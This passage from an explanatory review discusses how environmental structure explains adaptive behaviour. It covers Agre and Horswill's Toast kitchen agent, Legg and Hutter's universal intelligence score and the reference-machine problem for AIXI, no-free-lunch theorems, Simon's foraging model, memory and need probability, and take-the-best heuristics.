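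Agre and Horswill number the positions along the chain to show that all materials pose essentially the same problem. A slice of bread and an egg differ only in the length of their chains and the names of the actions.

The reductions remove most of the states from the problem. If each tool can be clean or dirty, the numbers for the kitchen with ten eggs, three whisks and two spatulas are:

| Description of the kitchen | Number of states |
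|---|---|
| Ten eggs, three whisks and two spatulas | 312,500,000 |
| One egg, one whisk and one spatula | 20 |
| One egg, with tools that reset themselves | 5 |

The ten eggs alone have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint states, and a policy written out in full would need an entry for each. Toast's table needs five entries, one for each state of a single egg. An eleventh egg would multiply the number of joint states by five but add nothing to the table.

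#### Several dishes at once

Toast can cook two dishes by switching between them. Agre and Horswill prove that this achieves both goals if two conditions hold. The bindings must have no objects in common, so that work on one dish cannot undo work on the other. The switching must also be *fair*, meaning that the cook always returns to each dish after a finite number of steps. A cook who always chose toast over eggs would not be switching fairly.

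Sharing a whisk violates the first condition as stated, since both bindings then include it. This does no harm once the cook can treat the whisk as always ready. Sharing a burner is more serious, because one dish can occupy a burner for a long time.

Each route through these reductions, from the full kitchen to the single chain, corresponds to a working version of Toast. This explains why programs with different control structures resemble each other. It also shows which features of a kitchen can substitute for each other. For example, a cook needs either a sink or a large stock of clean whisks, but not both.

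### The counter as memory

A cook with several eggs in progress has to keep track of which ones they are. A program could store a list, but it would then have to keep the list accurate as the kitchen changed. Toast instead follows conventions that let it see which eggs are in progress.

In the original version, an egg was in progress if it had been broken. (The printed formula selects an *unbroken* egg, the opposite of what the surrounding text describes.) A later version used location instead, so eggs on the counter or in the frying pan were in progress and eggs in the refrigerator were not. Toast only had to face its workspace and look for an egg, because any egg it found there would be one it was cooking.

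Both conventions work only if the kitchen is in the condition that the cook's own habits would leave it in. They break down in different ways when someone else interferes:

| What someone else does | If place shows which eggs are in progress | If breakage shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a whole egg from the refrigerator on the counter | Toast cooks an egg nobody ordered | Toast ignores it |
| Cracks an egg inside the refrigerator | Toast ignores it | Toast treats it as in progress |
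| Puts a bowl with a broken egg back in the refrigerator | Toast loses track of it | Toast carries on, if it looks there |
| Dirties the whisk | Toast washes it | Toast washes it |

In the last row, having no stored plan is an advantage. Toast checks the whisk's condition when it needs to use it, so it doesn't matter who dirtied the whisk. Agre and Horswill describe the algorithm as relatively robust to unexpected disturbances for this reason. This holds for changes in a tool's condition, but Toast's only record of its orders in progress is the kitchen itself, so a moved egg has much the same effect as a false memory.

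A cook can also use place to keep two dishes apart. Agre and Horswill describe a cook with two workspaces who cooks whatever is in front and turns round from time to time. The direction the cook is facing determines the binding, much as Polly's heading stored its direction of travel. The rule for turning must be chosen carefully to be fair to both dishes. A cook who has no memory, sees only one workspace at a time and turns away at the sight of a broken egg will turn back and forth for ever if there is a broken egg in each workspace. The cook can avoid this by turning away only from eggs that are finished or cooking by themselves.

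Real cooks also use the placement of objects as memory. For *Actions, Artefacts and Cognition*, De Léon (2003) filmed ten people preparing a meal in their own kitchens. One man kept track of which knives he had sharpened by where he put them down. Another, Marcus, put mushrooms back on the board upside down after rinsing them, so he didn't have to remember which were done. A third kept salt and sugar in identical tins and told them apart by where they stood.

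Marcus also had an accident much like the egg on the counter. He usually got out everything he was going to use, but this time he had also put out two peppers and a leek that belonged to another recipe. When he noticed them, he had to check the recipe before he could put them away. Toast would have cooked the extra egg, because it has no recipe to check against its counter. De Léon filmed ten volunteers while they talked about what they were doing. The study is good evidence that some people rely on such conventions, but it does not measure how much memory they save.

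### Partitions in everyday life

Agre and Horswill see the kitchen as one case of a much wider pattern, in which surroundings allow people to make one decision without thinking about most of the others. They list fourteen kinds of structure with this effect and call five of them partitions:

- Activity: people treat sewing and bathing as separate things to do.
- Space: a cook prepares two recipes on different parts of the counter.
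- Material: decisions about the cloth for a shirt don't affect the flour for a cake.
- Time: people do different things at different hours, or do one thing only after another has prepared the way for it.
- Role: different people have different jobs, as in Simon's organisations.

The rest of the list is more varied. It includes maintenance, such as restocking a pantry before any particular meal requires it, and warnings, such as the smell that gas companies add to natural gas so that people don't have to keep checking for leaks. It also includes moving materials along fixed paths, as on an assembly line, where a worker can tell from a part's position alone what to do to it next.

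The formal theory covers only some of this list. The proofs about Toast use resettable tools, adequate supplies, irreversible changes and places that record what is in progress, but not warning signs or the boundaries between activities. For those two, Agre and Horswill give plausible examples but do not show exactly what each structure allows an agent to leave out.

### Food that does not wait

The kitchen in the proofs is also simpler than the simulated one. The proofs deal with dishes made from a single material, while the omelette in the sample run combines three eggs and a pat of butter. They also assume that nothing changes while the cook does nothing. That is true of an egg in a bowl, but a pancake on a hot burner keeps cooking until it burns. Fairness guarantees only that the cook will return to the pancake eventually, which may be too late. In the sample run, Toast flipped each pancake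 ten ticks after spooning the batter into the pan and took it off ten ticks after that, so the program handled the timing, but the theory does not explain why it could.

The cooks de Léon filmed put a good deal of effort into timing. One man had spices in hot oil before he had finished chopping the onion, so he hurried to keep the spices from burning. Another found his potatoes nearly done long before the rest of the meal, so he switched off the hot plate and left them in the hot water. Two of the cooks also planned a little, by starting with the parts of the meal that would take longest. Their plans were very general, which fits Agre's view that a plan is one resource among several and does not dictate each action. But the outline of Toast's algorithm has no step for comparing how long different dishes will take.

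The proofs also rely on the assumption behind the idea of a lifeworld, that people use objects in customary ways. Agre and Horswill leave breakdowns and improvisation to later research. When a tool breaks, the cook can no longer return it to its ready state, so it stops being a tool in the formal sense and the reduction that relied on it fails. People also find new uses for things. Lisa, one of de Léon's cooks, needed 120 grams of coconut flakes but had no scales, only a measuring cup marked with weights for rice, sugar and porridge oats. She guessed that coconut weighs about the same as oats, used the oat markings, and checked the result against the 200-gram bag, which was about half empty. Every object in Toast's kitchen has a fixed list of operations, so the program could not have discovered this use of the cup.

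A larger weakness is that Agre and Horswill designed both the kitchen and the cook. They decided that eggs would move along a chain and that washing a whisk would affect nothing else. The proofs show that these features are enough for programs like Toast to succeed. That is a real result, because it wasn't obvious why so many different versions worked, but it doesn't show that actual kitchens have these features. Horswill could take Polly to another floor of its building and find shiny linoleum that his constraints ruled out, whereas a simulated kitchen contains only what its programmers put there. Agre and Horswill claim no "vast generality" for Toast's design. They do say the regularities it relies on are common elsewhere, and they support this with familiar examples rather than a survey of real kitchens or workshops.

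## Views on which adaptive behaviour needs no theory of the environment

Agre and Horswill explain at length why Toast succeeds at making breakfast, but one could fairly ask why that explanation is needed. It might be enough to count how many breakfasts Toast makes. It might also be possible to build an agent general enough to cope in any kitchen, or one that learns to work in whichever kitchen it is in. If any of these suggestions is right, nobody needs a positive theory of the environment.

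### Counting results

On one view, behaviour is adaptive if it reaches the agent's goal or, in biology, leads to more offspring, and we can find out whether it does by counting. Farmers bred faster horses and woollier sheep for thousands of years without a theory of heredity, by keeping the offspring of animals that did well. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works even if nobody knows how. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) take a similar approach to intelligence, which they call "unabashedly functional". They would give full credit to a machine that only looked up answers in a gigantic table, as long as it did well in enough environments.

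Counting also avoids the risk of relying on a theory that is plausible but false. Horswill's constraints on Polly's habitat could have been wrong in this way, but a record of collisions doesn't depend on them.

The problem with defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves is that luck affects that number. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins standing together in a forest. Lightning kills one, and the other goes on to have children. By this definition the survivor was fitter, although the twins did not differ in body or behaviour. Susan Mills and John Beatty used this case in 1979 to argue that fitness is a *propensity*, a tendency that an organism has because of its physical traits. A fair coin tends to land heads half the time even if it lands heads three times running. Similarly, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring we should expect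 it to leave in a particular environment, whatever number it does leave. Brandon had published a similar account in 1978.

If "fitter" only means "left more offspring", fitness cannot explain why one type left more offspring than another. Fitness can explain this if it is defined as a tendency to leave offspring. This definition also makes the environment relevant again, because an organism tends to leave four offspring in some conditions and not in others.

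A defender of counting can answer, largely correctly, that biologists estimate propensities by counting and that luck evens out in large samples. Suppose each animal of type A has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the winter, and each animal of type B has a 50 per cent chance.

| Animals of each type | Chance that B has more survivors than A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent |
| 100 | About 7 per cent |
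| 1,000 | About 3 in a million |

These figures assume that each animal's fate is independent of the others', and whether that is true depends on the island. If all the A animals live on one side and a single storm can kill everything there, a thousand animals provide little more evidence than one.

Independence can change which type is fitter. Suppose every plant of a steady type leaves 3 seedlings. A plant of a variable type leaves 6 in good conditions and 1 in bad, and each happens half the time.

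| Type | When conditions are good | Descendants of one plant after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Makes no difference | 9 |
| Variable | For half the plants every year | 12.25 on average |
| Variable | For all the plants in one year and none in the next | 6 |

A botanist who sows a hundred variable plants every year and pools the results will get the same tally in each of the last two rows, an even mix of sixes and ones. The average of 3.5 is better than 3, yet the variable type loses in the last row. The botanist can find this out by recording the year as well as the number of seedlings. But the botanist could record countless other things, and would choose the year because conditions vary from year to year and not from plant to plant.

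Counts also apply only to the conditions in which they were made. A robot that fails on average once in a hundred runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a fault. So 300 faultless runs are good evidence that a robot will fail less often than that, as long as future runs come from the same mix of conditions. Runs on a plain carpet are not, by themselves, evidence of how the robot will perform on a patterned one.

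Legg and Hutter give an example in which luck and fit are harder to separate. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. A sensible player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no then and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and conclude that we should credit an agent for taking actions that are likely to succeed given what it knows, not for succeeding.

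However, refusing the thirteenth note is the better policy with this questioner, so counting survivors ranks the two players correctly in this environment. The dim player was lucky to meet a questioner with whom the policy works. We can say that the sensible player is better in general only if we know, or assume, that few people who hand out banknotes are planning a murder.

### A score over every computable environment

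Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of an agent that did not depend on any one environment. Their informal definition is: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version gives each policy π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum is over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

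The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it excelled in one complex environment and was useless in the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, the ideal agent that Orseau and Ring started from, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the score as a definition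 and planned to look for a practical test that approximates it.

Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics rules out a computable world. If the actual world is computable, it is one of the environments in the sum. An agent with a high score does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Its designer would not need to know which of them it would face.

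### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. The length of an environment's shortest program differs between any two reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one machine will run on the other with a translator in front of it. That limit is reassuring for many purposes, but each bit of difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. An invented case with three environments shows the effect.

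| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coins | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A maze | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

On machine 1 the generalist scores 0.24 and the chess program 0.07. On machine 2, which has a very short code for chess, the same generalist still scores 0.24, but the same chess program scores 0.27.

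Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking can change in this way, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with no restriction on the machine, the effect can be as large as the score allows. Their paper showed how much AIXI, which Hutter devised, depends on this choice.

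Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, however poor. They then describe an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of possible environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. A reference machine can give this environment nearly all the weight. They call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

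Suppose the ordinary mixture has about 1 per cent of the weight and the punishing environment the other 99 per cent. AIXI is in the corridor, with the dogma that it must stay at office 2, where it earns a tenth of the maximum reward. It would earn the maximum at office 3. But AIXI expects a 99 per cent chance of earning nothing for ever if it leaves, so it values leaving at 0.01 at most and staying at 0.1, and it stays. Experience cannot correct it, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations for an agent that never leaves.

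Leike and Hutter give a case where such an agent does worse than chance. If the dogma is a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would make it right half the time. They also proved that:

- measured on any given machine, a version of AIXI built on some other machine scores as close to the minimum as we like;
- any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

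AIXI's Pareto optimality, an older result in its favour, does not distinguish it from any other policy. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, because for any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first policy's action where they first differ and punishes the second's.

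These results concern agents that act. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based, is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. When it predicts a computable sequence of bits, using a different machine changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting assumption. What an agent observes depends on what it does, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever taking the actions that would reveal the error.

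A defender of AIXI can call the dogmatic machines unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to find the natural ones by working out how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring that programs for some standard machine run on the chosen machine with only a short translator would not exclude a dogmatic machine like the one in the corridor, which needs a translator of only about seven bits. Requiring a short translator in the other direction would not exclude simple dogmas either, because that translator has to describe the dogma, and one as simple as "stay" takes few bits to describe. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

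Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version that does, and its average performance approaches the best still possible from the situation it has reached, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it has to try things that it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous, which Horswill would not let Polly do at the staircase at Brown. The agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap that no policy can escape, because every policy is then equally good.

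So the universal score still depends on assumptions about environments, but they are in the choice of reference machine, where they are harder to notice. A designer who picks a machine on which staying put scores well is assuming something about the corridor, even if unintentionally.

### Agents that keep learning

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent cannot store the best policy for all of it. Such an agent does better to keep adjusting to its present circumstances than to settle on a fixed policy, and nobody has to describe the world to it. The embedded automata of Lewandowski and colleagues are always too small to store the best policy for their whole world, however many cells they have.

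A simple example shows that there is a good case for the view that adaptive behaviour needs no theory of the environment. A delivery robot arrives every morning at a building with two entrances, one of which is locked. Each day there is a 95 per cent chance that the open entrance is the same as the day before. The robot can remember only one fact. If it learns on the first day which entrance is open and never updates that fact, it will choose correctly only about half the time in the long run. If it updates the fact every day and tries the entrance that was open the day before, it will choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, without any information about who locks the doors or why.

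In a building where q is 0.05, the same robot, which expects a repeat, is right only 5 per cent of the time, while a robot that expects a change is right 95 per cent of the time. In general, expecting a repeat is right with probability q and expecting a change is right with probability 1 − q, so if every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each rule is right half the time on average. Remembering yesterday therefore helps a robot only if it also has the right rule for using the memory.

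A larger robot could learn the rule too, by counting how often the entrance has stayed the same. If it then expects whichever has been more common, its success rate approaches q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. Averaged evenly over all values of q, that is three-quarters. But counting works only because q stays the same from day to day. Without that assumption the robot may gain nothing from its records:

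| What is equally likely | Chance of another repeat after two in a row |
|---|---|
| Every value of q, which then stays fixed | 3/4 |
| Every sequence of repeats and changes | 1/2 |

In the bottom row, the chance would still be a half after a thousand repeats.

### No free lunch

The bottom row is an example of a *no-free-lunch theorem*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 rules for predicting each day from the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

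David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general result in the 1990s. In its simplest form, it concerns a learner that sees the correct labels for some cases and has to predict the labels of others. All learning algorithms have the same expected error if these conditions hold:

- there are finitely many possible cases and labels;
- every way of assigning labels to cases is equally likely;
- only cases that the learner has not yet seen count towards its score;
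- a prediction is either right or wrong, with no credit for coming close.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) defends the restriction to unseen cases. Without it, an algorithm could do well just by repeating the answers it had already received.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, under the same conditions, a learner cannot get round the theorem by learning which assumptions to make. They imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers. A creature survives a day's test only if its output equals its input. Over three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, exactly one in nineteen of the survivors will pass a test with a new input on the fourth day, the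 same proportion as in a population that had never faced a test. The same counting applies to someone who hopes to learn from many solved problems what the next one will be like.

The theorem assumes that every assignment of labels is equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. This is a very strong assumption about environments, though it looks like no assumption at all. The theorem therefore does not show that learning is impossible in the world we live in, or that all learning algorithms are equally good there. For search problems, Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling which option has which value always gives a problem that is also in the set. They argue that the classes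 of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. On a real hillside, for example, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

Legg and Hutter defend their score, which favours simple environments, with the same reply. The reply is correct. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods do better than others when simple problems are more likely and there are enough options to search, but adds that the advantage need not be big.

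A weaker limit holds even without averaging over all patterns as if they were equally likely. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows, for several definitions of success, that for every machine for learning patterns in streams of bits, there is another that can learn everything the first can and more, so there is no best learner.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods were never claimed to work without assumptions. These methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, a set of hypotheses chosen in advance. We can prove that such a method makes good use of whatever model it receives. Whether the model suits the problem is a separate question, and an engineer who knows something about the environment can answer it better.

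Ebtekar and colleagues aim for a more general approach. They accept that every learner starts with a bias that does not come from the data, and propose a version of Solomonoff induction that favours whatever is easiest to specify from the information already available. The title is enough to specify the text of *Hamlet* to someone who knows the play, but anyone else would need every word. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that its own program already contains extra information about the data. This strong result about prediction helps a designer who does not know how to rank hypotheses. But it also shows why prior information about the environment is valuable, since only that information could give another predictor an advantage. The result also does not help an agent that has to act and may never see the results of the actions it avoids.

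The work on big worlds also assumes that the past is some guide to the future. In practice, Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's continued adaptation by how much lower its prediction errors are than those of an agent that has stopped learning. If the past were no guide, the difference would be zero.

### Which claims survive

Agre and Horswill's argument combines claims about what adaptiveness is, how we recognise it, and what it takes to explain it and predict where else it will occur. Counting an agent's results refutes the claim about recognition, at least for the conditions sampled. It does not refute the claim about what adaptiveness is, because a propensity to succeed is always a propensity to succeed in some environment.

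The universal score challenges the claim about definition more directly, since it rates an agent without naming the environment it lives in. But the rating is still a weighted sum of results in particular environments, and the choice of weights can change which of two agents scores higher. The score does not refute the claim about explanation either, though for pure prediction it reduces what an explanation has to include. Solomonoff induction will eventually predict any computable sequence, so an explanation of its success may need to include little more than that the sequence was computable and not too complex.

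An agent that learns can do well in an environment that nobody has described, which Agre and Horswill do not quite deny. Learning also weakens the claim about prediction. If mistakes do little harm, we can put the delivery robot in a new building and let it find out which rule works, without anyone predicting the answer. This is a bad method at the top of a staircase, where a mistake can do serious damage. Even where the method works, we can't explain the robot's success without mentioning that the locked door seldom changed, or that it changed in some regular way. An engineer needs that explanation to decide whether to send the robot to the building next door, even though the robot can work without it.

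## Evidence on whether environmental structure decides which behaviour succeeds

If the structure of an environment explains why a behaviour works there, measuring that structure should let us predict which behaviours will succeed before anyone tries them. Horswill did this on a small scale when he took Polly to other floors and another university. The no-free-lunch theorems show that success depends on some assumption about the environment, but they don't identify which features to measure. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed such features since the 1950s and compared them with how well behaviours performed.

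The claim that environmental structure decides which behaviour succeeds faces a harder test when researchers predict the winner in advance, because they cannot adjust the prediction to fit the outcome. Someone who already knows which behaviour won can nearly always find a feature of the environment that goes with winning, such as an even number of lifts.

### A creature that needs only food

Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Simon described that structure mathematically in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined a creature that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths, with meals at a few of the branch points. The creature goes to food if it can see any, and otherwise picks a path at random and looks again. It has no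 map and makes no plans beyond the food in sight.

Its survival depends on two features of its world and two of its own:

- p, the share of branch points that have food;
- d, the number of paths leading on from each branch point;
- v, the number of moves ahead that the creature can see;
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings dᵛ new branch points into view at the limit of its sight. The creature has to see food within H − v moves, because it may need another v moves to get there. It starves if none of the points that come into view by then has any food, and the chance of that is

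(1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

The first row of the table below describes a creature in a fairly poor world, and the other rows differ from it in one or two of the four numbers.

| | p | d | v | H | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 103 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Food is ten times rarer | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 103 | 37 per cent |
| Rarer food, and the creature sees one move further | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 103 | 1 in 20,000 |
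| Rarer food, and the creature stores about ten times as much | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 1,003 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Food as in the starting case, but fewer paths | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 103 | 92 per cent |

The same simple rule is almost perfectly safe in the first world, but in the second it gives a creature only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving ten searches in a row. The environment also affects which abilities are worth having. With ten paths at each branch point, seeing one move further is worth about as much as storing ten times as much food, whereas with two paths, seeing one move further only doubles the number of points that come into view. Simon later compared the structure of tasks and the actor's computing abilities to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

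These odds are predictions about the maze derived from Simon's assumptions, not findings about animals. One assumption is that food is scattered at random. If the food in the starting case instead came in clumps of ten points that the creature always saw together, the share of points with food would be unchanged, but the creature would make only a tenth as many separate finds. Its chance of starving would rise to about 37 per cent. Someone who had measured only p and d would badly overestimate its chance of surviving.

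Simon also assumes that paths never rejoin. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of his model, puts the forager on a grid and shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter where resources are rare. Direct movement matters more on a grid than in Simon's maze because a creature that wanders on a grid keeps seeing the same ground, which can't happen in the maze. Sight also helps less on a grid. If the creature sees every point within v steps, a step straight ahead brings 2v + 1 new points into view, so increasing v from 3 to 4 raises the number only from 7 to 9.

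Simon also turned the model into a short story, which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle of long rooms with one-way glass doors, and a few of the rooms have a table laid with food. He looks through the doors, walks towards any table he sees and eats whatever is on it. Then he develops a taste for white French bread, and later for ripe olives, and he spends more of each day searching. The castle is the same, but fewer of its rooms will satisfy him, so p depends on what the creature will accept as well as on the environment.

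### The chance of needing something again

John Anderson and Lael Schooler measured real environments, rather than inventing one as Simon did. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), they started from the idea that a good memory should keep handy whatever its owner is most likely to need. They estimated how likely people are to need information again using three records: words in *New York Times* headlines, words adults spoke to children, and the names of people who sent Anderson email.

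In all three records, the odds that an item would appear fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly as the time since its last appearance increased. The pattern was close to a *power function*. An invented example shows how this differs from the more familiar exponential decay, in which a quantity halves at regular intervals. Both columns start at 100 and reach 50 on the fourth day.

| Days since the item last appeared | Power function | Exponential decay |
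|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 25 | 3 |
| 64 | 12.5 | Practically 0 |

People forget in much the same way. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested himself on lists of syllables in the 1880s, did most of his forgetting in the first day or so. Anderson and Schooler also found counterparts in their records to two other well-known facts about memory: people remember things better if they have encountered them often, and the spacing between encounters matters.

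The match is impressive, but psychologists had known the shape of the forgetting curve for a century, so Anderson and Schooler explained it rather than predicted it. The curves also match only in their general shape. How steeply recall falls varies with the material and the kind of test, and a count of headlines doesn't determine it. Averaging can also produce such curves by itself. If some news stories fade within days and others last for months, each may decay exponentially while their average looks like a power function, and the same is true of strong and weak memories. The two curves could therefore have the same shape without either being adapted to the other.

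Two later studies are stricter tests. In one, *Need Probability Affects Retention* (1997), Richard Anderson and colleagues changed how people's need for information varied with the delay, and retention changed too. Because they controlled the need, averaging alone can't explain the effect. But a short experiment can show only that people adjust to demand, not that the demands of ordinary life shaped human memory.

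In *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues (2016) analysed 19 years of observations of which chimpanzees met which others. The chance of two chimpanzees meeting fell with the time since their last meeting, again roughly as a power function. The researchers therefore expected chimpanzee memory to fade in the same way, and when they reanalysed earlier memory data, it did. They derived this expectation from the environment, but the memory data had already been collected and they knew from the human result what to look for.

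### One good reason or several

A more direct way to test the importance of structure is to compare decision rules across many environments. *Take-the-best* is a rule for choosing between two options, for example to guess which of two cities is larger. The person considers one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. They stop at the first cue that favours one city and choose that city.

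Whether it is wise to ignore the other cues depends on how accurate they are and how they are related. Suppose there are three cues, each of which always favours one option, and the first is right 80 per cent of the time. Take-the-best then uses only the first cue, while the competing strategy takes a majority vote among all three.

| The other two cues | Take-the-best is right | The majority is right |
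|---|---|---|
| As good as the first, with independent errors | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Copies of the first | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Right 60 and 55 per cent of the time, with independent errors | 80 per cent | 72 per cent |

Each rule wins in one environment, and they tie in the other. Anyone who knew how reliable the cues were and how their errors were related could have predicted the winner.

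Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage found a general condition under which take-the-best always makes the same choice as a *linear rule*, which adds up the weights of the cues favouring each option and chooses the option with the larger total. The two agree if they use the cues in the same order and each weight is greater than the sum of all the weights after it. Martignon and Hoffrage called such weights *noncompensatory*, because later cues can't outweigh an earlier one. When errors are independent, the ideal weight for a cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right. In the last row of the table, the weights are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20. The second and third add up to only 0.61, so even the best possible use of all three cues would always follow the first. In the top row, all three weights are 1.39, so the second and third together outweigh the first.

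The proof is sound, but it compares take-the-best with a particular linear rule. If that rule is poor, take-the-best will be equally poor. Someone who has to estimate the weights also needs a fair amount of data to find out whether the condition holds.

In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rules on 20 real data sets, including school drop-out rates, professors' salaries and the number of eggs that fish lay. They repeatedly split each set at random into halves, fitted each method to one half, and used it to predict which of two items scored higher, first in that half and then in the other. They compared the rules mainly with *multiple regression*, the standard statistical method for estimating the weights of a linear rule, and also with a rule that gave every cue the same weight.

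| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 per cent | 68 per cent |

Regression did best on the cases used to fit it and worst on new ones. It has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for all the others, and in a small sample many of those estimates reflect chance. Take-the-best only has to rank the cues, so it is less prone to this error.

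Martignon and Hoffrage's condition can't explain why take-the-best won, because noncompensatory weights guarantee only that it will tie with a linear rule. The explanation must also include how few examples the methods had to learn from, which is a fact about the learner's history. With enough examples, regression would estimate its weights accurately and lose this disadvantage, even if nothing in the environment changed.

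The contest's design also helped the simple rules. In the main comparison, the researchers reduced numerical cues to two values, high and low, which discarded detail that regression could have used. Ordinary regression also has no safeguard against fitting chance patterns in the data, while many modern methods do.

Later work confirmed that the structures exist but supported a weaker claim for the simple rules. In *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (2013), Özgür Şimşek checked 51 natural data sets for noncompensatory weights and two related conditions, and found that all three were common. This is better evidence than another comparison of accuracy alone would have been, because it covers the structures themselves as well as which method did best. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017), by Marcus Buckmann and Şimşek, then compared simple rules with much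 stronger methods, including random forests and support vector machines, on 56 data sets. The simple rules were on average only a few percentage points behind the best method, and in many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some amounts of training data.

Being a few points behind on average is a good result for a rule that uses two or three cues, but it no longer supports the idea that ignoring information is generally better than using it. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this criticism precise in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). They built families of statistical models with a setting that controls how strongly the model relies on prior assumptions. At one extreme, the model is ordinary regression, and at the other it makes the same choices as a simple rule. The most accurate models were usually in between, giving some cues less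 weight without discarding them.

A different prediction is that people will pick the rule that suits their environment. Experimenters have tested this by fixing the environment's structure before anyone makes a choice. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) asked people to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them after each choice whether they were right. The right answers favoured take-the-best for some participants and weighing all the cues for others. Over many trials, people moved towards whichever worked better. In a simulated stock market, however, Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer (2006) found that people who had learned a rule that suited the market tended to keep using it after the market changed and the rule no longer suited it.

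### Measuring simulated worlds

Researchers who build artificial creatures can set the structure of an environment exactly and run as many trials as they like. In the early 1990s, some of them classified environments, and others ran experiments without measuring the environments they used. *Dependence of Adaptability on Environmental Structure in a Simple Evolutionary Model* (Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau, 1996) reviews both kinds of work and tries to combine them.

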